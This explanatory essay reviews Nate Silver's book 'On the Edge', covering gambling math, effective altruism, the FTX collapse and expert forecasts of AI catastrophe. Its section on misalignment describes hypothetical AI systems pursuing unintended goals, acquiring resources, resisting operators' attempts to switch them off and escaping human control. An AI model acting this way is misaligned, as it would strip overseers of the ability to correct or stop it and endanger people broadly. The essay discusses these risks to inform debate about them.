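# Nate Silver's On the Edge: AI risk, p(doom) and the technological Richter scale

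## The book and the risk-takers it describes

*On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything*, published by Penguin Press on 13 August 2024, is a book by the American statistician Nate Silver about people who make decisions by weighing probabilities against payoffs. Its subjects include poker professionals, sports bettors, venture capitalists, cryptocurrency traders and the people building artificial intelligence. Silver argues that they share a way of thinking, and that it has been winning in American life.

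Nate Silver, born in 1978, was a professional poker player before he became the election forecaster most readers know. In the book's introduction, which accompanies WBUR's *Nate Silver talks risk in his new book 'On the Edge'* (2024), he says he left a consulting job and played professionally from 2004 to 2007. Late in 2006 Congress passed a law that made it hard for online poker sites to move players' money, and the inexperienced players whom professionals relied on for income drifted away. Silver wanted the legislators responsible to lose their jobs, began to follow politics, and in 2008 founded FiveThirtyEight, a website of statistical election forecasts. He left it in 2023 and now writes the newsletter Silver Bulletin and consults for Polymarket, a prediction market (an exchange where people bet on events, so that the prices serve as probabilities). He still plays poker, and the actuary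 Jim Lynch notes that he finished in the top 100 of the 2023 World Series of Poker Main Event.

*On the edge* (Silver, 2024) has two parts. Part 1, "Gambling", covers poker, casinos and sports betting in four chapters, "Optimization", "Perception", "Consumption" and "Competition". A "Halftime" follows, with a chapter numbered 13 on the habits of successful risk-takers. Part 2, "Risk", begins with "Acceleration", which is about Silicon Valley. The next three chapters, "Illusion", "Quantification" and "Miscalculation", cover cryptocurrency, effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good) and the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Chapter ∞, "Termination", covers AI, and the last chapter, numbered 1776, is titled "Foundation".

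The book sprawls because Silver took three ideas to his editor, on gambling, game theory and AI, and the book combines all three, according to National Review's *Nate Silver’s Latest Doesn’t Glitter* (2024). AI was a minor part of the outline, Silver told his former colleague Walt Hickey in *Nate Silver, On The Edge*.

He interviewed nearly 200 people. For the AI chapters, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, lists these:

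- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone
- Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress
- Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger
- Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong
- a pseudonymous commentator called roon

Mowshowitz, whom Silver also interviewed, calls these sources excellent but thinks Silver accepted Altman's version of OpenAI's history too readily. The list also leans toward people from circles that worried about AI long before ChatGPT, including Yudkowsky, Cotra, Alexander and Habryka.

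### The River and the Village

Silver calls the people he writes about the River. He told Hickey that his first choice was "the pool", but a river better suits a sprawling ecosystem that includes people in Las Vegas, Silicon Valley and Wall Street. Most Riverians are not rich or powerful, but they are overrepresented among people who are.

Silver sorts the Riverians' traits into two clusters. The cognitive cluster is analytical reasoning, abstraction (deriving general rules from particular cases, or "model building") and decoupling, which means judging a question apart from its context, such as a painting apart from the painter's behavior. The personality cluster is competitiveness, a critical temperament, independence of mind to the point of contrarianism, and risk tolerance. Silver distinguishes independence from contrarianism itself. A person who orders chocolate because she likes it is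 independent, while one who orders it because her friend ordered vanilla is contrarian. Risk tolerance here mostly concerns careers and opinions, so a Riverian who defies the consensus at work may be quite timid elsewhere.

The rival group, the Village, consists of people in government, much of the media and parts of academia, with left-of-centre politics tied to the Democratic Party. Silver describes it as a community that decides by consensus, avoids risk and ejects members who say the wrong thing. Villagers also tend to do the opposite of decoupling by adding context, such as who is speaking and where an idea came from.

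Riverians find Villagers paternalistic and neurotic, and think party loyalty has corrupted their expertise. Villagers think Riverians are naive about politics, are blind to their own privileges, and take less risk than they pretend to. Silver told Hickey that both sets of complaints are mostly true, though he calls the River his tribe.

### Expected value

The concept Riverians use most is expected value, the average result of a choice. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In the example from The Daily Economy's *Village and River at the Poker Table*, a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and costs $20 on tails has an expected value of $40.

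Silver applies the idea to a hand that the professional Tom Dwan played on a livestream. Dwan's opponent, known as Wesley, bet all his chips, and Dwan had to match the bet or fold. Dwan's cards were good enough only if Wesley was bluffing. Let P be the pot, including Wesley's bet, let C be the price of the call, and let p be the probability of a bluff. A call wins P with probability p and loses C otherwise:

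expected value of calling = p × P − (1 − p) × C

Folding is worth zero, since the money Dwan had already put in was gone either way. The call therefore breaks even when

p = C / (P + C)

Silver puts the threshold at 25%. Setting C / (P + C) equal to one quarter gives P = 3C, so the pot before the call was three times the size of the call. The final pot, including the call, was $3.1 million, which implies a call of about $775,000.

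Silver guesses that a tentative read of Wesley's state of mind moved Dwan's estimate from 20% to 24%, and that physical mannerisms, such as how quickly Wesley put his chips in, moved it to 29%. At the implied stakes, calling loses about $155,000 on average at 20% and $31,000 at 24%, and gains about $124,000 at 29%. Dwan called, and Wesley was bluffing. By Riverian standards, the call at 29% would have been just as correct if Wesley had turned over the winning hand. A single hand can't show whether 29% was a good estimate.

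The same arithmetic explains the quarrel over the 2016 presidential election. Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, while prediction markets gave him around 17% and the Huffington Post about 2%. The reviewers in The Point, a magazine of essays and criticism, imagine a bet that pays $500 if Trump wins and costs $100 if he loses. On average, the bet loses $88 if his chance of winning is 2% and gains $74 if it is 29%. It breaks even at 100 / (500 + 100), or 16.7%, which is almost exactly the market's price, so a person who trusted the markets would have had no reason to take or refuse the bet.

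Silver's model gave Trump a 29% chance of winning the 2016 election, while betting markets put it at 17%. After Trump won, the Village criticized Silver for a bad forecast, because people who wanted to know who would win had taken 29% to mean that Trump would lose. Some Riverians had compared the two numbers and bet on Trump, and they thanked Silver for the profit. He came to treat 2016 as a "litmus test" of who belonged to his tribe.

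The Point's reviewers object that this defence has little to do with accuracy and nothing to do with democracy. They are partly right about accuracy. Trump could also have won if his true chance had been 15% or 50%, and a profit on one bet proves little more than a loss would. Forecasters should be judged on a long record, in which events they give a 29% chance should happen about 29% of the time. Silver maintains that FiveThirtyEight has routinely beaten the prediction markets, but he concedes that this may not mean much because elections attract so much uninformed money.

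### Equilibrium

The calculation for Dwan treats the frequency of Wesley's bluffs as fixed, but Wesley chooses how often to bluff and would choose differently if he knew how Dwan decides when to call. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies (Ep. 251)* (2025), Silver remarked that people grasp expected value much more easily than equilibrium.

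Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. A player who throws rock, paper and scissors at random, each a third of the time, averages zero whatever the opponent does. If both play this way, neither can do better by changing alone. But if one player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent can throw paper every round, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of the stake. Silver warns, "Exploit and you risk being exploited." Here, throwing only paper works until the first player notices and throws only scissors.

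The Dwan hand has the same structure. A pot three times the call means that Wesley bet half of what was in the pot before he acted. In a simplified version of the hand, if a quarter of Wesley's bets of that size are bluffs, Dwan does equally well by calling and by folding. Dwan should always fold if Wesley bluffs less often than that, and always call if he bluffs more often. So 25% is both the caller's threshold and the bluffer's equilibrium rate. Small physical cues matter so much among good players because, as Silver explained to the economist Tyler Cowen, host of Conversations with Tyler, equilibrium play leaves a player indifferent between options, so any reliable read tips the decision.

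Solvers, the programs that compute equilibrium play in poker, randomize their choices on almost every hand. Silver imitates them by glancing at the tournament clock, bluffing on a high number and playing passively on a low one. The baseball pitcher Justin Verlander similarly throws his excellent fastball only about half the time, because batters who knew it was coming would hit it more often. Mowshowitz, in the gambling part of *Book Review*, thinks players overrate true randomness, which is necessary only against opponents who would detect a pattern and exploit it. He also thinks players exploit weak opponents too little, especially in sport. Silver applies the idea beyond games, asking for instance what incentives make people behave as they do on Twitter.

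### Who is missing from the map

Mowshowitz accepts that the River and the Village exist, but objects that they leave out most of the country, especially Trump's supporters. He says these people hate the Village but don't think in probabilities any more than Villagers do, and mostly find the River alien. He calls them the Wilderness and regards them, rather than the River, as the Village's natural enemy. In *Uncertainty is unpleasant and we work hard to talk it away*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) asks where to put Senator Ted Cruz or the Republican justices of the Supreme Court, whose careers are as cautious as any Villager's. He suggests a third group, the Fort. National Review adds the Republicans who passed the 2006 gambling law.

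Silver has an answer to half of this criticism. He told Hickey that the two groups are rival elites, each perhaps half a percent of the population, so heleaves out schoolteachers and farmers deliberately, though The Point also faults him for it. That doesn't explain the absence of Republican politicians, who are an elite by any definition. Silver does discuss Trump, and excludes him from the River for lacking abstract, analytical reasoning, but a scheme meant to explain who holds power in America needs a place for Trump and his party, and Silver's has none.

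Some critics also question how much risk these people take. The Point's reviewers argue that the real winners are casino owners, who take no risk because the odds guarantee the house its profit. Silver's own reporting supports them. After seeing figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he told Hickey that such firms have good years and great years but never a bad one, and that he was not sure venture capitalists take much risk. Gelman finds the title misleading, since good gamblers do not risk everything. The evidence mostly favours these critics, and if they are right, the habit of calculating an edge is what unites the River. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Silver for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise considers the use of expected value the most important Riverian trait, ahead of risk tolerance.

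Dave Karpf (2024), a media scholar at George Washington University, makes a different criticism in his Foreign Policy review, *‘On the Edge’ Puts Its Bets in the Wrong Places*. His main complaint is that the book lacks any notion of systemic risk, and that Silver celebrates the winners and neglects what their gambling does to everyone else. Karpf argues that the stock market at least produces useful information about companies, whereas a sharper betting line on a basketball game is worth nothing to society. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Silver, who writes about gambling addiction and calls many of these industries predatory. But it does identify a limit of the method, because a bettor's expected value counts his own gains and losses, and other people's only if he chooses to include them.

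That limit matters most where the book turns to AI. The Daily Economy's *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating* criticises the book for never properly connecting its two halves, and Silver for blurring his main contrast with further types, such as foxes and hedgehogs. The first complaint has substance, because skill at poker doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI risks. Poker players tightly limit their bets so they can keep playing, while an AI company, if its critics are right, may be risking everything on behalf of people who never agreed to the bet.

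Several reviewers nonetheless recognise their own circle in the River. Gelman is "pretty sure" that he lives there. Mowshowitz, a former professional gambler and trader, found no errors in the gambling chapters. The investor Peter McCluskey, in *Book review*, writes that Silver mostly describes "my tribe" and estimates, partly from direct experience, that the book is at least 95% accurate. But he wants to play down the tolerance of risk. He puts up with the stock market because it has helped his finances, and he is preparing for high-risk decisions about AI because he sees no way to avoid them. Insiders are good sources on how the River thinks but much weaker ones on the Village, which Mowshowitz in particular describes as a hostile power. The Cato Institute's reviewer expects the book to date quickly but still values it as a rough and troubling guide to how some of one's neighbours see the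 world.

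## Effective altruism, Sam Bankman-Fried and the risk of ruin

Effective altruists apply the River's expected-value reasoning to donations and careers, where some options can do enormously more good than others. Silver told 80,000 Hours that malaria nets in Africa must do something like 100,000 times as much good per dollar as a gift to Harvard's endowment. The movement was at most fifteen years old at the time and had grown out of small networks in Oxford, the San Francisco Bay Area and online. Wiblin roughly estimated that half of the giving it inspires goes to global health and wellbeing, and half to everything else, including AI risk and future pandemics.

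The rationalist community overlaps with effective altruism. Rationalists, many of whom met through LessWrong, try to reason more accurately, for instance by stating their beliefs as probabilities. Silver thinks the two groups are less alike than outsiders assume, and that they differ mostly in manner. He describes effective altruists as reserved and worried about public relations, and rationalists as willing to say what they think even if it offends people. A friend of Wiblin's responded, "I wish that were true." Wiblin partly accepts the contrast, and says effective altruists avoid side controversies to save their credibility for the problems they consider most pressing. Silver leans toward the rationalists on this point because he thinks voicing an unpopular opinion is often altruistic.

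### Silver's objections

Silver agrees with much of effective altruism but does not count himself a member, mainly because of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped inspire the movement, holds a strict version. Silver tests this version with a thought experiment that McCluskey quotes in his review. Silver offers to painlessly kill the ten people who matter most to you in exchange for saving eleven random strangers. A strict utilitarian should accept, because more people would live.

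Almost nobody would, and McCluskey says he is too selfish to. But most people would also refuse to kill ten strangers to save eleven other strangers, so part of the horror comes from the killing rather than from favouring loved ones. A cleaner test of impartiality would be to ask which group to rescue when there is time to reach only one.

Silver is "almost ready to endorse" rule utilitarianism, on which people follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. He likes it because it involves working out what equilibrium a way of behaving leads to. Wiblin raises the standard problem that a rule can be made more and more specific until it covers only the case at hand, at which point following it is no different from judging each act separately. He still thinks rule utilitarianism works much better in practice.

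McCluskey and Wiblin reply that the movement is less utilitarian than the book says. McCluskey says the committed utilitarians mostly stuck to writing philosophy, while people who reject pure utilitarianism made most of the decisions about where to donate and which charities to found. He suspects that he and Silver disagree mainly because they look at different wings of the movement. Wiblin says that in the early days he saw effective altruism as an attempt to keep the good part of utilitarianism, helping others a lot with little sacrifice, and drop the rest. I think these replies mostly succeed against the thought experiment, since people can have good reason to buy malaria nets without accepting strict impartiality.

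They do less to answer Silver's complaint about numbers. People make a back-of-the-envelope estimate, label it as one, and later treat it as firm. He gives the example of an attempt to weigh animals' welfare by their neurons, which would make an elephant worth more than a person. A rough figure does no harm when one option is thousands of times better than another. But once donors have funded the obvious bargains, they compete for smaller advantages, and a small error can turn a good bet into a bad one. Silver still thinks people should calculate, and he would like governments to do more of it. When a dog named Dakota ran into the New York subway shortly before rush hour, officials had to weigh its life against the delay to commuters.

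His remaining objection comes from game theory. If one football team trains hard and the other wants everyone to have fun, the first team wins. Likewise, Silver argues, a movement that trusts strangers and won't defend its own interests will eventually attract people who exploit it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players* (2024), he says this happened when the extremely competitive Bankman-Fried took over a movement of less competitive people. He concludes that altruists need to be somewhat partial to their own group. But FTX is better evidence for distrust than for partiality, because a movement could inspect its donors' accounts and still value a stranger's life as highly as a friend's.

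### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research and then, in 2019, FTX. According to Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, Alameda overextended itself on crypto bets, and when they failed, Bankman-Fried covered the losses with FTX customers' deposits. Mowshowitz, in *Sadly, FTX*, put the customer funds at about $10 billion and wrote that some of the money went into venture capital funds and a large stake in the brokerage Robinhood. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later, Prospect reports, a New York jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven charges of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. What remains of FTX has agreed to pay victims $12.7 billion.

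### The coin flip

In early 2022, months before the collapse, Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a hypothetical bet in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. The bet had a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear, and Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure that the second Earth would add as much value as the first, then went along with the hypothetical. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

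Silver retells the bet as a fair coin that either slightly more than doubles the world's value or destroys it. Suppose heads multiplies the value by 2.02. Then one flip has an expected value of

0.5 × 2.02 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.01

and the expected value grows by 1% with every flip. The chance that anything is left halves each time.

| Flips | Expected value | Chance of survival | Value if the world survives |
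|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1 in 2 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1,131 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1.28 million |

After ten flips, the average outcome looks slightly better than the world we started with, but 1,023 of every 1,024 possible worlds are gone and the whole average comes from the one that remains. At Cowen's original odds of 51%, the chance of surviving ten flips rises slightly, to about 1 in 840. In either version, a person who cares only about expected value should keep flipping, and would almost certainly destroy everything.

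### The Kelly criterion

Gamblers have a standard way to avoid this. The Kelly criterion is a formula for the share of one's money to stake on a repeated bet so that the money grows fastest in the long run. If p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar staked, the share is

f = p − (1 − p) / b

For an even-money bet that wins 75% of the time, this gives half the bankroll. For the coin that pays 2.02, the profit per dollar is 1.02, so the share is 0.5 − 0.5 / 1.02, or about 1%.

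The reason is that gains and losses multiply. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + 1.02f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run of flips about half are wins, so a typical win and loss together multiply the bankroll by

(1 + 1.02f) × (1 − f)

This product is largest when f is about 1%, but even then it is only 1.0001, so the bankroll needs roughly 14,000 flips to double. At a stake of about 2% the growth disappears. Above that the bankroll typically shrinks, although every bet still has a positive expected value. When f is 100%, one loss multiplies the bankroll by zero and no later win can restore it, so a Kelly bettor never stakes the whole bankroll on a bet that can lose it. Cowen's game risks the whole world each time and doesn't offer a 1% stake, so a Kelly bettor would decline to play.

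Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly formula and rejected it. In a 2020 Twitter thread, he imagined having $100,000 and being offered, only once, a bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times his stake. Under the formula, he would stake about $10,000, but he said he would stake more like $50,000. He thought the formula assumed that each doubling of wealth brings the same increase in happiness. He said his own utility was closer to linear because he meant to give his money away, so the second billion would do as much good as the first. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, the blogger Sarah Constantin replies that the formula doesn't need the assumption about happiness, because it follows from repeatedly betting a share of one's bankroll.

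Constantin grants that staking everything every time maximises expected value, because the average includes the extremely rare worlds in which the bettor never loses. Kelly betting gives a better median result. The mathematics doesn't settle which strategy to prefer. That depends on whether outcomes that will almost certainly never happen should dominate one's choices, and I find it hard to see why they should when the other outcomes are ruin.

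The assumption about charity is also doubtful. Constantin points out that a donor funds the best projects first, so the tenth grant to an organisation should do less good than the first. Effective altruists did not always recognise this. In an April 2022 interview that Constantin quotes, Wiblin told Bankman-Fried that doing good doesn't have declining returns, at least not on the scale of any one person's fortune, and that gambling $10 billion on a double-or-nothing flip was "not so crazy" for an altruist. After the collapse, Wiblin told Silver that returns on causes like AI risk decline hugely and that a donor with $10 billion would struggle to find more to fund.

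### What Silver learned from the interviews

Silver talked to Bankman-Fried five or six times before, during and after the bankruptcy, including in the Bahamas and at his parents' home in California. Bankman-Fried consistently said that people who never risk ruining themselves are not taking enough risk, just as people who never miss a flight are getting to the airport too early. Silver thought he meant it, and considers the attitude partly pathological, because a good gambler maximises returns while keeping the risk of ruin very low. By that standard, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was a tolerable gamble, because Musk could lose the money and still be very rich.

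Silver also came to think that Bankman-Fried was bad at estimating risks. According to Confino, Bankman-Fried could not see that Bitcoin might fall. In December 2022, after handing FTX to bankruptcy lawyers, he still had access to its live trading records, and Silver realised that he imagined the exchange reopening with himself in a central role. Some months before the trial, Silver asked whether he would accept a plea deal with two years in prison, and he said he would have to think about it. Given the 25 years he received, rejecting such a deal would have reduced his expected time in prison only if his chance of conviction was below 8%, and a crypto lawyer told Silver that the government's case was overwhelming. Silver guesses that Bankman-Fried's decision to testify added 10 to 15 years to his sentence.

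Silver thinks effective altruists should have seen trouble coming. Their largest funder had said he would gamble the world on a coin flip, and former colleagues at Alameda were unhappy with him. McCluskey sees another warning sign in the millions of dollars Bankman-Fried spent on Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress. Silver thinks this spending cost Flynn the race because voters found it strange and annoying. Wiblin had heard the coin-flip remark but dismissed it as the kind of thing people say in philosophy seminars. Some outsiders were more alert. A trader who was about to join a firm funded by Bankman-Fried in early 2022 recalls in Asterisk that a lawyer familiar with financial fraud was alarmed by the details.

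But these were signs of recklessness, and Silver, despite his access, did not detect the fraud in advance either. He blames the altruists' trusting nature on a lack of "skin in the game", whereas poker players learn from losing money when they believe a bluffer. But Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that invests for profit, also praised Bankman-Fried, which this explanation doesn't account for. Silver also suggests that everyone saw the celebrities and former heads of government around Bankman-Fried and assumed that somebody else had checked. That explanation fits both the altruists and Sequoia better.

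### Reasoning, judgement or values

Critics of Bankman-Fried disagree about what went wrong. Some blame the habit of calculation itself. David Morris argues in *"Earn to Give" and the Ethics of Mediocrity* that effective altruism's focus on measurement led inexorably to "earning to give", or getting rich in order to donate, which the philosopher William MacAskill had urged on Bankman-Fried when they first met. A milder criticism is that expected value alone is not enough to judge a bet. Introducing Silver on the podcast Mindscape, the physicist Sean Carroll cited the philosopher Lara Buchak's idea that a sufficiently terrible worst case can be a reason to refuse a bet with a good average outcome.

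Silver mostly blames Bankman-Fried's judgement. He calls him a "pretty bad" maximiser of expected value and, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nate Silver’s risky business*, attributes "impulsive overconfidence" to him. Poker players use the word tilt for emotional play that costs them money. They usually associate it with losing, but Silver thinks winning can be as dangerous, particularly when a few contrarian bets pay off and prove other people wrong. McCluskey thinks Silver's verdict of incompetence is too simple. In his view, Bankman-Fried was mostly competent, but early successes made him delusional about the possibility of his own mistakes.

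Wiblin suggests that the problem may have been Bankman-Fried's values, because a decent person would have put an enormous penalty on stealing in their calculation. He also favours treating expected value as one input alongside common sense and other people's opinions.

I think each explanation is right about a different decision. Cowen stipulated the odds in the coin flip, so Bankman-Fried's mistake there was giving ruin no special weight, and better forecasting could not have changed his answer. His response to the plea deal was poor judgement by any decision rule. Taking the deposits would have been wrong even with excellent odds, because the money belonged to other people. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reproduces a report of the sentencing, at which Judge Kaplan described a man willing to flip a coin on the existence of life on earth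 and then said that the funds "were not his to use".

Mowshowitz found this part of the book a letdown. Michael Lewis had already told the story in *Going Infinite*. Silver writes that Bankman-Fried might have been the River's "president", and Mowshowitz worries that the book makes him more central to the River, and especially to effective altruism, than he was. That seems right about ideas, since the movement's thinking came from other people, but it is less convincing about money. In 2022, 80,000 Hours introduced Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist projects, and it disavowed its praise of him after FTX collapsed.

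### Bankman-Fried and Altman

Silver gives Bankman-Fried so much space partly to compare him with Sam Altman. He interviewed Altman in mid-2022, when OpenAI knew how good its next models were but the public did not. Altman used expected-value reasoning to defend building AI. He argued that it might go catastrophically wrong for civilisation, but that the risk was worth taking because AI could also end global poverty and lengthen human lives.

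Silver doubts that Altman would flip Cowen's coin at 50/50, though one of Silver's sources thought Altman might at 90/10. Ten flips at those odds would leave only a 35% chance of survival. Silver finds it reassuring that Altman is not a strict utilitarian and openly values his family and friends far above strangers. He also thinks Altman has better judgement than Bankman-Fried, and he told 80,000 Hours that Altman's candour on Twitter makes him more trustworthy in some ways.

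Wiblin replied that a difference in judgement is not a deep one, because both men were willing to take risks with other people's wellbeing. He considers two other differences more important. Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe, while Altman has said publicly that AI could kill everyone, which gives governments a chance to step in. FTX's depositors also bore the losses without sharing in the winnings, whereas everyone stands to benefit if AI goes well, even if Altman benefits far more than most.

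The first distinction is stronger, but a warning helps only if someone can act on it. An FTX customer who learned the truth in time could have withdrawn their money, whereas nobody can opt out of the effects of AI. The second shows that the bet might be good for the public, but not that the public has agreed to it.

Both also depend on how far one trusts Altman, and Mowshowitz thinks the book essentially repeats Altman's "party line" on OpenAI's history. Silver himself gives some reason for caution, since he thinks the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023 was more an ordinary dispute over internal struggles and a lack of transparency than an effective altruist coup. A chief executive can be frank with the public about the dangers of AI and still withhold information from his board.

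## The probability of an AI catastrophe, and whether to stop

Altman admits that AI could cause a catastrophe, so his case for building it works only if that is unlikely enough. Silver considers how likely it is in "Termination", the book's chapter on AI. People who worry about AI call their estimate p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Silver puts his own between 2% and 20%.

### From a misaligned AI to a catastrophe

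An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The chapter draws mostly on Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to argue that this might be dangerous. Developers can't specify everything people value, so a system may learn a goal that only resembles the one they intended. Greater intelligence won't fix the mistake, because a system can pursue almost any goal intelligently, including one people would find pointless. Nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system has reasons to acquire resources and resist its operators. And if AI speeds up AI research, the system may outgrow human control before anyone notices the problem.

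In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paper clips uses up everything, including people, to make more. Silver told 80,000 Hours that people sometimes take this too literally, since Bostrom meant it to be slightly cheeky.

The argument fails if any of its steps fails, so one way to get a number is to estimate each step and multiply. Hadshar reproduces an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considered the period up to 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that they will then have strong incentives to do so. He put the chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive at 40%. Finally, he gave a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage:

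0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

Someone who accepts every figure except the third, and thinks it should be 4%, gets 1.4%. Two people can therefore agree about most of the argument and still reach estimates that differ tenfold, as the ends of Silver's range do.

McCluskey says Silver listened carefully to Yudkowsky but found him too much of a hedgehog (a thinker with one big idea) and preferred more uncertain models such as Cotra's. Mowshowitz complains that the book cuts the arguments about risk short. This matters because a reader who gets only the final percentages can't tell which step in the argument people disagree about.

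### What counts as doom

The chapter distinguishes three meanings of doom. The narrowest is human extinction. A broader one is the loss of humanity's long-term potential, which is how the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe, and it includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. In the third, people live on but AI systems keep them in check. Silver told 80,000 Hours about a similar world, in which AI systems and a few chief executives hold 90% of the decision-making power while everyone else plays excellent video games.

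Many people who give public estimates don't say which of these they mean. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio giving a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, giving 10–25% that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Both descriptions would fit a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity as well as extinction. Other researchers give estimates far outside this range. Roman Yampolskiy says 99% and Yann LeCun effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In that survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried.

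A 2023 survey of AI researchers used more careful wording, asking for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question, which the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put to their audience beforehand. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

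### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that fixed the definitions in advance. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, and then argued and forecast again in mixed groups. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

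For AI, the organisers asked about two outcomes. A catastrophe meant that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or reduces it to fewer than 5,000 people. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
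| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the experts also thought catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was more than five times as likely. Silver's 2–20% range includes both groups' medians for catastrophe, but only the experts' median for extinction.

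Other figures in circulation measure different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Another pair of estimates, about 2% and 0.2% respectively, comes from the smaller number of participants who also answered a survey after the tournament.

That survey helps explain the gap. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. If AGI were the only possible cause of extinction, the superforecasters' two figures would imply that they gave it at most about a 22% chance of arriving by 2070, though dividing medians gives only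 an approximation. So their optimism came partly from expecting AI to develop slowly. But even assuming AGI by 2070, the experts' median was six times as high.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about whether an AI could in practice kill everyone. Sceptics argued that this would be extraordinarily hard because millions of people live in remote places, and an AI would gain little by hunting them. The other side replied that AI might use engineered diseases or technologies nobody has invented yet, and that it would need to succeed only once. The sceptics' argument is much stronger against extinction than against catastrophe or a loss of control, since an AI could take power without reaching people in remote places.

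### Experts or superforecasters

Silver sides with the experts and criticises the Village for ignoring what he calls a scientific consensus on AI risk. McCluskey thinks "consensus" is a little strong. The expert figures also come from about 30 people, who were an unusual group. Commenters on the institute's announcement point out that 42% of the tournament's experts, across all subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. People who already took these risks seriously may have been more willing to join and to stay. Silver told 80,000 Hours that he fears groupthink in the field, and that he would probably give more money to work on AI risk but bring in people with other backgrounds.

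There are also reasons to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates. Their track record comes from questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to events decades away. Participants who were best at predicting others' answers, which might be a sign of good judgement, gave lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters did better on this measure only because they predicted other superforecasters well, and they are a small community whose members often talk to each other.

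Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those from people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect surprised the team, but that the answer format probably mattered less for tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject.

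*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months, despite payments for good arguments. Silver writes that the participants who disagreed about AI "really didn't get along". McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, says this is wrong, and wonders whether Silver or Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasting, made the mistake. McCluskey got along well with people he disagreed with, found everyone sane, and thought they differed over a few very important factual claims. Other participants recall long gaps between replies and teammates they knew only by username, so boredom may have been a bigger obstacle to persuasion than hostility.

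More discussion might not have helped. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes how the institute later brought together 22 people from the two extremes. The worried group gave a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. After 50 to 100 hours each, they understood each other's arguments but had barely changed their estimates. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030, but the best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

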